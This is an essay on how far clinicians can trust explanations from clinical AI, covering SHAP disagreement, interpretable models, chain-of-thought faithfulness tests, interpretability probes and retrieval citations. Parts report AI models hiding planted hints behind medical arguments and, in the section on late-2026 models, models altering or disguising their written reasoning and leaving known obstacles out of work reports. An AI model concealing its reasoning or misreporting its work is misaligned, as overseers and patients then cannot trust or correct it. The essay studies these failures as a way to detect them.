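Since each method makes its own choices, two methods can rank the inputs differently for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often run into such disagreements. The interviewees cared most about whether two explanations had the same leading inputs, in the same order, with each input moving the result in the same direction. They ignored differences in the raw scores, which the methods calculate on different scales.

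The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Hospitals should not expect nurses to resolve such conflicts when people who work with these tools every week usually have no sound way to do so.

The amount of disagreement varies a great deal. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of disease. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* (2026), both methods ranked the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age as the top three, and the study presents this match as strong evidence that these are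 the core predictors. The match is reassuring about what the model uses, but both methods query the same model, so they can agree perfectly even when the model is wrong about patients. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This would spare users the confusion, but they still wouldn't know which explanation had been right.

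Clinicians seem to mind conflicting explanations less than data scientists do. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, Australian intensive care staff mostly tolerated them when using a prototype that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The staff saw the three main factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but the second method's three factors didn't include it. For another patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently. One senior doctor remarked that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was "not that great", because the staff would look for the cause themselves.

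That attitude is sensible for an alarm, because someone goes to the bedside whatever the stated reason. It is riskier for a discharge recommendation, because the patient goes home and nobody is there to look for the real cause. Another senior doctor preferred the second method's explanation because it "fits with my ground truth". This shows that the doctor found the explanation plausible, but not which method was faithful.

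### Models that people can read

With a readable model, people don't have to choose between explanations, because the model's own arithmetic is the explanation. Developers make a model readable by restricting its form, and several forms suit clinical work.

Point scores are the most familiar models that are simple enough to read, and physicians have devised hundreds of them by hand. The clinician answers a few yes-or-no questions, adds up the points and looks up the risk. An algorithm can now use data to choose the questions and the points. Rudin gives an example from criminal justice with five items, each worth plus or minus one point, and totals that correspond to risks from 11.9% to 95.3%.

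Small decision trees and rule lists consist of if-then statements. To keep them short, an algorithm can minimise the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin's best-known example predicts rearrest from three rules about age, sex and previous offences. On data from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that uses more than 130 factors.

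Additive models can handle many more inputs. They give each input its own curve and add up the heights:

log-odds of the outcome = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Log-odds are a rescaling of probability that lets contributions be added together. A clinician can print each curve and see, for example, how risk changes with age. Some versions also include terms for a few pairs of inputs. The extra risk from having both oxygen need and prior admissions would then get its own entry, whereas SHAP would split it between the two inputs.

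*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an additive model of this kind that predicts 30-day readmission, as the discharge agent's risk tool does. It gave one patient an estimated risk of 93%. The four largest contributions came from the patient's inpatient visits: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three months. Each added between 0.21 and 0.31 to the log-odds, and together they would raise a 10% risk to about 25%. Unlike SHAP shares, these contributions are the numbers the model adds up to calculate the risk.

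Concept-based models apply a similar idea to images. A network first estimates findings that a clinician would recognise, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart, and a simple formula then combines them into a diagnosis. A radiologist who disagrees about the fluid can correct that entry and see the diagnosis change. However, only the formula is readable, and the radiologist still can't see how the network found fluid in the pixels.

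A readable model can still have thousands of terms. Caruana and colleagues' readmission model had 4,456, and they showed only the top six for each patient. No physician will read all of them on a ward round. A hospital team could check the most influential terms before the model goes live, and the physician could see the few that mattered for one patient.

### The asthma rule

The best argument for models that people can read comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana and colleagues describe. Several institutions wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical formula. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient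 who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, and guessing would score 0.5.

Another team in the project was testing a system that learned readable rules, and one of those rules was that a history of asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Using the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk.

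If the rules had picked up this pattern, the neural networks certainly had too. The researchers knew ways to fix the asthma problem in a network, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For instance, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

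Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on data from 14,199 of these pneumonia patients. The asthma effect appeared again, as one downward step on a chart, which an expert could delete or redraw. The charts for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also wrongly showed lower risk, which nobody had noticed in the original study. Another chart showed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had recorded every normal value as zero. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes software for making such repairs by hand. In its pneumonia example, the editors removed the apparent benefit of asthma and smoothed out a sudden rise in risk around age 86.

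In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) returned to pneumonia data from 1989 to measure the problem. The odds of death were more than 30% lower for patients with a history of chest pain, 20% lower for those with asthma and 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease. These effects hardly depended on the type of model, so a readable model learns the same dangerous pattern as any other and only makes it easier to find.

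Ordinary testing would probably not have found the asthma rule, because test patients from the same hospitals would have received the same intensive care, and the rule would have improved the model's score. Finding it took a reader who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Such a reader could still miss a false pattern that happened to match clinical expectations. Readable models also have the breakfast problem. Martin and Haufe cite work showing that linear and additive models can give weight to inputs that, on their own, have no relation to the disease.

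### Rudin's case and the dispute over accuracy

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, hospitals and courts should stop explaining black boxes and use readable models instead. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin's main argument is that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. If an explanation is right in 90% of cases, the user cannot tell whether the case in front of them is among the 10% where it is wrong.

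An approximation may even predict well while using different inputs from the original. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so the formula could match the scores even if COMPAS never used race directly.

Rudin's other arguments are practical. When staff can see what a score includes, they know which facts to add themselves, such as a daughter's absence. A score with more than 130 inputs also gives staff many chances to mistype one. And companies have little reason to sell a three-rule model that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes that no organisation should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well, or at least that sellers should have to report how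 accurate the readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a stricter version of the rule, which requires the deployer to prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate than complex ones, at least for structured data with meaningful columns, such as age and blood results. The evidence on such data mostly supports this, provided that the readable model is a modern one. Many researchers, including Lundberg and Lee, have assumed that readable models are much less accurate.

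| Task | Older readable model (logistic regression) | Modern additive model | Black box (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day readmission, Caruana and colleagues | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Admission from the emergency department, Şakiroğlu and Çolak | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.821 |

The second row comes from *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Şakiroğlu and Çolak, 2026), which used 387,407 visits to one hospital in Boston. The models were trained on patients from earlier years and tested on patients from later ones. The black box's lead over the additive model was statistically significant but tiny. Given 1,000 pairs of patients, each with one admitted and one sent home, the black box would rank about four more pairs correctly. Logistic regression would rank about 75 fewer pairs correctly than the additive model, which helps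 to explain why people who remember only the older methods believe in a large trade-off. The models predicted doctors' past decisions, so the study does not show that any of them would improve admissions.

Readable models are sometimes noticeably less accurate than opaque ones. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones, but notes that combining many decision trees makes them much more accurate and less readable. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains on images and that readability is harder to define for them, but maintains that developers can make image models somewhat readable without losing accuracy.

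Readable models also take more expert time to build, and Rudin concedes that many organisations have nobody trained to do it. Some critics of black boxes are less strict than Rudin. Hackstadt, a computer science student, argues in the essay *Beyond Explainability* (2026) that rigorous testing should come before readability, and that post-hoc methods should be used to audit whole models but never to explain a single prediction to a patient. Auditing seems a reasonable use of SHAP, because an auditor who looks at thousands of charts can notice that asthma keeps lowering the predicted risk, and has time to find out why.

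### Which parts of the agent can be readable

No point score or additive model can read a nurse's note, search a guideline library and write a discharge recommendation. Rudin's rule requires an equally good readable alternative, so it does not apply to the language model at the centre of the agent.

Readable models can, however, work well for the tools that the agent calls. Readmission risk, for example, is predicted from structured data, where such models do well. The hospital could replace the risk model it bought years ago with an additive one trained on its own patients. Its clinicians could inspect the main curves for anything like the asthma effect, and the agent could give the physician the largest contributions to the prediction along with the 12%. Buying such a tool would also be easier than persuading a vendor to explain an old one.

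The physician would then know exactly how the tool reached 12%, but not how the language model turned 12% into "low risk" or chose which notes to read. If the agent missed the note about Mrs. K.'s daughter, and the risk model had no input for help at home, the discharge could be unsafe even if every contribution on the chart was correct.

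## Whether a language model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

A physician can ask the language model how it turned 12% into "low risk," which is impossible with a risk score. Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. For Mrs. K., it might read, "Weight and oxygen stable for 48 hours, readmission risk low, guideline criteria met, so recommend discharge." Reading this takes no training in machine learning, and it looks much like what a colleague would write in the notes.

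Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that the instruments medical educators use to grade trainees generally assume that what a person writes is a meaningful account of how they reasoned. Somebody has to test that assumption for a language model before people trust its stated reasoning as they would a colleague's.

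### How the text and the answer can come apart

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and computes each from all the text before it. When it reaches its recommendation, that text includes both Mrs. K.'s record and the reasoning the model has just written. The record can therefore influence the recommendation directly or through the written reasoning. Suppose the words "home tomorrow?" in the doctor's note are enough to make "discharge" the most likely recommendation, whatever reasoning the model writes. The model will still write sensible steps about weight and oxygen, because it was trained to produce such text, but those steps will not affect the recommendation.

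Some systems give the recommendation first and the reasons afterwards. Those reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation, so they are a post-hoc explanation even though the same model wrote both. They may still name the right facts, but the order doesn't guarantee it.

Hospitals and most researchers see only the text that goes into a commercial model and the text that comes out, so they test its reasoning by changing the input and watching the output. In an ablation test, they remove something that the reasoning relies on and check whether the answer changes. In a hint test, they add something that should not matter and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

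### Blanking out the evidence

When Jiang and colleagues revised their review in October 2026, they had found only one clinical study that used ablation to test a model's reasoning. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blanked out the quoted words for one step at a time, asked the question again, and counted the step as causal if the answer changed.

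One question concerns a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells containing large bubbles full of microbes. The model's three reasoning steps cited the infections, the colouring and the blood cells. For the first ablation, the researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections". But the next sentence of the question still mentioned hospital stays due to "his bacterial infections", so the edit removed almost no information.

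When the researchers blanked out the text supporting a step, the answer changed for only about 10% of steps, with a range of 10% to 12% across the three models. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong, and take this as a further sign that the stated reasoning did not determine the answers. For ChatGPT-5, removals corrected 31% of wrong answers on average and made 5% of right answers wrong.

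Those two percentages have very different bases, because ChatGPT-5 had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. An average removal therefore spoiled between four and five right answers and corrected between two and three wrong ones. ChatGPT-5's accuracy fell from 92% to 90%, and the other two models also lost accuracy, so the cited facts were of some use to the models, even if few were indispensable. Afolabi and colleagues call the pattern likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning but not proof, partly because a model may react to the blank left by the removed fact.

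### Planted hints

For their hint test, Afolabi and colleagues used the same 100 questions, each with an added line that labeled one option as correct. All three models scored 99% or 100% when the label was true, and they usually followed it when it was false.

| Model | Accuracy with no hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
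| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | Almost never |

It is not very surprising that the models followed the hints, because developers train them to use what users tell them. It is more troubling that ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations gave a medical argument for the wrong option without any sign that the argument had started from a planted hint. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, but Claude followed the hint in about 80% of cases whether or not its explanation mentioned it.

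The study may somewhat overstate how often the models failed to mention the hint. The researchers searched for phrases such as "according to the hint", which would miss subtler mentions, and they allowed only two to four sentences of reasoning. Another kind of bias had almost no effect. After three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, the models were given a question where it was not, and they wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. Earlier studies had found that the position of the answer did sway language models, so a hospital cannot assume that one generation of models will have the same weaknesses as the last.

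A note such as "home tomorrow?" in a ward patient's record is an unintended hint to the agent. A hospital could measure its effect without access to the model's internals. It could take a few hundred old records, add such a note to a copy of each, run the agent on both versions, and count how often the recommendation changed and how often the stated reasoning mentioned the note.

The kind of hint makes a large difference. In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues tested seven kinds on 1,804 medical questions, with each hint pointing in turn to two different options, and collected about 189,000 responses from seven models. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did so less than 10% of the time when the hint implied the answer through structured background information, and also when the hint referred to the model's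 own earlier response. A discharge agent would constantly encounter both kinds, since it reads structured records and may read its own conclusions from the day before. Hints written as clinical guidelines did the least harm to the models' reasoning and rarely swayed their answers.

*MedOmni-45°* tested seven models, which are now old. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 82.8%, but its reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20% to 30% of the relevant cases. QwQ-32B, a freely available model, had the lowest accuracy, at 78.2%, but scored 84% on mentioning hints. Ji and colleagues describe a trade-off between performance and safety, but seven models are too few to establish one. Their results show that a buyer cannot infer from a model's exam score how honest its explanations are.

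Tests on medical images suggest the same. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions about chest X-rays and altered either the text or the image. One of their scores measures whether the explanation attributes the answer to what caused it. Commercial models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%, although some of the open-source models answered just as accurately. In a check with four readers, radiologists' ratings agreed well with the automatic scoring on this measure. Planted text also changed the explanations more than planted visual cues did. A model's explanation about a shadow in the left lung may therefore depend more on the wording of the referral than the radiologist reading it would expect.

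### What careful reading can catch

Reading an explanation closely cannot replace these tests. Afolabi and colleagues took 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum, had each of the three models answer them, and asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the answers without knowing which model had written which. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency, and lowest on potential harm. The lay raters gave all three models similarly good marks for trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness.

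Lay people tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. The groups were small, and the lay raters averaged about 25 years old, so they may not resemble the patients on a medical ward. But if the pattern is general, Mrs. K. would have trouble noticing that an agent's explanation of her discharge was weak. Even the physicians rated only whether an answer was accurate, logical and safe, not whether its explanation was faithful.

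### The Causal Faithfulness Score

A second clinical ablation study appeared in September 2026. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, put 150 exam questions to six models, most of them open ones that a hospital could run itself. Each model answered and listed about five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Their Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

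CFS = (number of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer) ÷ (number of cited concepts)

A score of 1 means every cited concept was necessary, and 0 means the model would have given the same answer without any one of them.

The worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and had an alcohol use disorder. The question is what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which controls calcium, and explained its choice by citing DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition.

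| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal features present from birth | Same | Unused |
| Heart abnormality | Different | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Same | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Different | Causal |

Three of the five concepts were causal, so the score is 0.60. By this measure, the jaw, the palate and the mother's drinking appeared in the model's stated reasoning but did not affect its answer.

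The model inferred DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands, and neither appears in the case as Bolla and colleagues print it, so it is hard to see what the researchers could have removed. Of the three cited concepts that the case does contain, only removing the heart abnormality changed the answer.

Across all six models, 23.3% of cited concepts were causal. The share was highest for anatomical findings (31.8%) and lowest for symptoms (19.2%). Surprisingly, right answers scored lower than wrong ones (0.212 against 0.398). Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach right answers by a shortcut, such as a familiar pattern of words, and then add a plausible clinical explanation. If so, a model could do well on an exam despite poor reasoning that would fail on an unusual patient.

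Bolla and colleagues also compared the models with one another. On average, two models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the total number of different concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common would overlap by one in nine, or 11%. They warn hospitals against treating agreement between two models as a second opinion.

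The warning is reasonable, but the 8.8% figure supports it less than it seems to. When each model answered the same question ten times, its lists overlapped by only 3% to 13%, depending on the model. Either the models' stated reasons change almost completely between runs, or the comparison counts different wordings of the same idea, such as "cardiac anomalies" and "heart defect", as different concepts. If wording is the main cause, two models could share most of their reasoning and still score near zero.

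### When two findings each suffice

Both ablation studies remove one thing at a time, which is a problem whenever several good reasons support the same decision about a patient. Suppose the discharge agent's language model recommends discharge if either Mrs. K.'s weight or her oxygen level has been stable for 48 hours.

| What the model can see | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Stable weight and stable oxygen | Discharge |
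| Stable oxygen only | Discharge |
| Stable weight only | Discharge |
| Neither | Keep in hospital |

The model cites both facts, and both support its recommendation. But removing the weight changes nothing, because the oxygen is enough, and removing the oxygen changes nothing, because the weight is enough. The Causal Faithfulness Score is 0 out of 2. Now suppose that the model required both facts. Removing either would change the recommendation, and the same explanation would score 2 out of 2. The score can thus be at its lowest when the evidence is strongest. (SHAP avoids this particular trap and would give each fact half the credit in both cases.)

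Right answers may score low for a more innocent reason. An easy question contains several clues that point to the right option, so losing one makes no difference. When a model gets a question wrong, it has often found no clear set of clues, and a small change to the question can change its answer. Bolla and colleagues' data fit this explanation. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0.035 on the 102 easiest questions and 0.382 on the 23 hardest. The data also fit the shortcut explanation, since easy questions may also be the ones that a model can answer from a familiar pattern.

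To separate the two, researchers would have to remove concepts in combination. Five concepts allow 31 combinations instead of five single removals, which is more work but still feasible. If the answer stayed the same after researchers removed everything the model had cited, redundancy among the cited facts could not be the reason. Both studies acknowledge that single removals can miss such effects, and Jiang and colleagues make the same criticism of the Afolabi study.

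Random variation, by contrast, raises the score. A model's answers vary from run to run, so some will change after a removal that had no effect. When Bolla and colleagues repeated unaltered questions, about 27% of OpenBioLLM's answers differed from its usual answer to the same question. Removing a concept changed 28% of its answers. If both tests used the same settings, almost all of that model's apparent faithfulness could be chance. For DeepSeek-R1 the figures were 8% and 33%, which leaves a real effect. Unstable answers also tended to score higher, as expected if chance raises the score, and wrong answers tend to be unstable.

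For these reasons, neither the 10% nor the 23.3% estimates how much of a model's reasoning is true. The results do support a narrower conclusion that is useful on a ward, which is that a recommendation often doesn't depend on a fact cited for it. If a nurse finds that the scales were faulty and corrects Mrs. K.'s weight, the agent may well recommend discharge again without citing the weight.

Ablation has a further limit that better designs would not remove. Both studies deleted parts of the question and let the model write new reasoning, so they tested whether the cited facts mattered, not whether the written steps did. Jiang and colleagues note that a changed answer does not by itself show that the original explanation was faithful. The model may have used the oxygen reading in a very different way from the one it described.

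### False reasoning or incomplete reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) challenges hint tests, arguing that leaving out a hint does not make an explanation unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across a very large network, so any short account of it in English must leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe other factors that did drive the answer, which would make it incomplete rather than false.

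They tested this on general-knowledge and science questions, mainly with three small open models. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Others hid the answer in computer-readable metadata or marked it with black squares. A standard hint test classified at least 80% of the resulting explanations as unfaithful. The researchers then replaced the whole chain of thought in each of these cases with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so at least some of the reasoning classified as unfaithful had affected the answers.

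They also asked for many explanations of the same answer. If an explanation omits the hint only because it is short and selective, another attempt may include it. With the professor hint, one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. For the metadata and the black squares, more attempts made little difference in the small models.

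Their most informative test separates the two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. Applied to Mrs. K., with invented numbers, it would go like this:

- Without the "home tomorrow?" note, the model gives discharge a probability of 40%.
- The researchers add the note but make the model use the reasoning that it wrote without it. The probability rises to 50%, so the direct effect of the note is 10 points.
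- They take the note away again but insert the reasoning that the model wrote when the note was there. The probability rises to 70%, so the effect through the reasoning is 30 points.

Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint influenced every small model's answers through its written reasoning, on every set of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore played a part in producing the answers and was not just added after the model had decided.

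This is a good argument against calling such reasoning fake, but it shouldn't reassure a physician. In the example, the note would have led the model to select the facts that favour discharge, and those facts would then have produced the recommendation. The risk to Mrs. K. is the same whether researchers call the resulting explanation "unfaithful" or "incomplete". Every sentence in it might be true and might have contributed to the recommendation, but the physician still wouldn't know that the argument began with a colleague's guess, which is the one thing that would make them discount it.

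The study's main results largely held in two bigger models, but none of its questions were medical. The program that judged whether an explanation mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. But when Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their checks using only explanations with no hint words, the findings held.

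Asking an agent for longer explanations can make its answers less accurate. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared 95 models on 87 tasks using real clinical text, such as extracting diagnoses from notes. When asked for step-by-step reasoning instead of the answer alone, 82 of the models did worse. The loss was usually small for the better models, at 3.5 points for GPT-4o, and it grew with the length of the reasoning in the four models that the researchers examined closely. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models lost less, so the loss may be smaller in newer models. A hospital can check by testing its own agent with and without step-by-step reasoning.

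### The models of late 2026

All the clinical studies used models that developers have since replaced, and no one seems to have published an ablation or hint test of the newest models on medical questions. The available evidence comes mostly from the developers, who read their models' reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. It suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to a model's real reasoning.

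OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, could change its written reasoning when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra did so in 60.9% of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. OpenAI considers this a bad sign, because reasoning that a model can alter on request is weaker evidence of what the model is doing. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found Astra more likely to disguise its reasoning, though it could not yet do this consistently on complicated problems. OpenAI added that the results do not mean Astra routinely deceives its users.

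Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with that ability depends less on the steps it writes, so more of the reasoning that leads from a patient's record to a recommendation can go unwritten.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Suppose the cardiology clinic had no free appointment for six weeks and a discharge agent booked one anyway. A report that read only "follow-up arranged" would be accurate, but the physician would send Mrs. K. home expecting somebody to see her within days.

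### Reading the activity inside the model

If a model's stated reasoning leaves things out, the alternative is to examine the computation that produces it. A model is a network of simulated neurons, and whoever runs it can record how active each one is at every step, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

A linear probe is the simplest tool. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with an imaginary model of three neurons. Researchers give the model many texts about cats and average each neuron's activity, getting 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and if later activity points the same way, the model is probably processing something about cats. A developer could build a similar probe for "a colleague already plans to discharge this patient" and see whether it responded while the model was writing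 about oxygen. The probe would detect only that one influence, and somebody would have to think of the influence first.

Researchers once hoped to map every concept in a model. In 2023 they found that combinations of neurons corresponded to recognisable ideas, and early maps of very small models looked promising. But when different teams mapped the same real language model, their maps differed. A combination that supposedly stood for "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to unrelated text. In December 2025, Smith explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main aim in favour of more practical work. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later.

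Other tools turn a model's intermediate activity into words. Zaman and Srivastava used one called the logit lens, which takes the activity partway through the network and calculates which words it would produce if the computation stopped there. When they applied it to explanations that never mentioned the Stanford professor, words such as "Stanford" and "professor" still ranked among the top five candidates at some points inside the model, often where it was starting a numbered step or writing a word like "however". The lens had detected a hint that the explanations left out, although this alone could not show that the hint changed the answer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer tool of this type, the Jacobian lens, and an improved version that more reliably reveals the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning.

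Anthropic has gone furthest in using such methods in practice. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving practical, and that some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its models are now based on these translations. But the translations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can also be plausible without being faithful, so researchers have to test them with hints and ablations, like any other explanation.

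Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that traced a decision through a model's internal activity. Most hospitals could not carry one out, because commercial vendors sell access to a model's answers but not to the network itself. To examine the activity behind Mrs. K.'s discharge, a hospital would need staff who knew how to use the tracing tools, and either the developer's cooperation or an open model running on its own computers.

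## Citations to guidelines and studies

A physician can check an agent's citations without knowing how the model works. Suppose the discharge agent writes that Mrs. K. meets the criteria for going home and links the sentence to a passage in the hospital's guideline library. A physician with the relevant medical knowledge can check that passage in a minute or two. Some doctors already work this way. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study in the United States and the Netherlands, one doctor preferred a particular search tool because it shows its sources, and checking references gave doctors a sense of security. Whether they should feel secure depends on how reliably the cited sources support the claims.

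### How an agent finds its sources

Developers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the chosen documents into passages and converts each into a long list of numbers, so passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A simple system searches once, while an agent can search again if the first results are poor.

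CORA, a research system for dermatology that Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built and tested, works as follows:

1. A language model plans the search. It picks which collections to search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. The search program returns the 50 best-matching passages.
3. The language model judges whether these are enough to answer the question and, if not, writes down what is missing.
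4. It rewrites the search to fill the gap and tries again, for up to three rounds in total.
5. Another program ranks everything found and keeps the best ten passages.
6. A second language model writes the answer from those ten and lists the ones it used, which become the links.

For Mrs. K., the first search might return general advice on discharge after heart failure. If the model detected that none of this advice covered poor kidney function, the second search could find the exception that ranked too low in the first.

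CORA judged its evidence sufficient for only 2,207 of 4,855 exam questions (45.5%), and Chanda and colleagues measured its accuracy on those questions alone. A hospital should find out what its own agent does when it judges its evidence insufficient. CORA's loop stops after three rounds even if it has not found enough evidence, and a physician would want a warning when that happens.

Searching only once can make a model's answers worse. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check each stage of retrieval on 200 questions for *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and together they covered a third of the statements a good answer needed. The two models, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.1, gave slightly less accurate and less complete answers with retrieval than without. Filtering out irrelevant passages and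 rewriting the searches helped considerably.

Newer models benefit more from access to clinical references. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports that letting Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash choose articles from a clinical reference library raised the share of its care plans that matched recommended practice from 83.1% to 88.9%. The model found the right article for 97.3% of treatment questions but only 56.1% of questions where the diagnosis was still open, since it was then unclear what to look up.

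### Sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, does not support the claim, or does not apply to the patient. Invented sources are the best-known problem and come mainly from models that cite from memory.

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, gave models 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases and told them to cite a PubMed number (a medical paper's catalogue number) for every claim. Of the 577 different numbers Claude Opus 4.6 gave, 88 (15.3%) belonged to papers on nerve and muscle disease, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 34 did not exist. A doctor who checked only that each number led to a real paper would have accepted 94% of them.

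Retrieval largely prevents fabricated citations, because the software links to documents it has fetched. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined 4,979 citations from OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool for clinicians, and could not confirm that any was fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the tool's claims, which is harder to check, so a vendor that quotes this result has addressed only whether its references exist.

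### Sources that do not support the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most cited measurement of how well models' sources support their answers. The team ran an automated checker, SourceCheckup, on seven models and 800 medical questions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement.

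The figures for whole responses look worse partly because one unsupported statement is enough to fail a response. If each statement had a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a response with ten statements would still fail about 40% of the time. The rate for statements matters more to a physician who relies on a single sentence.

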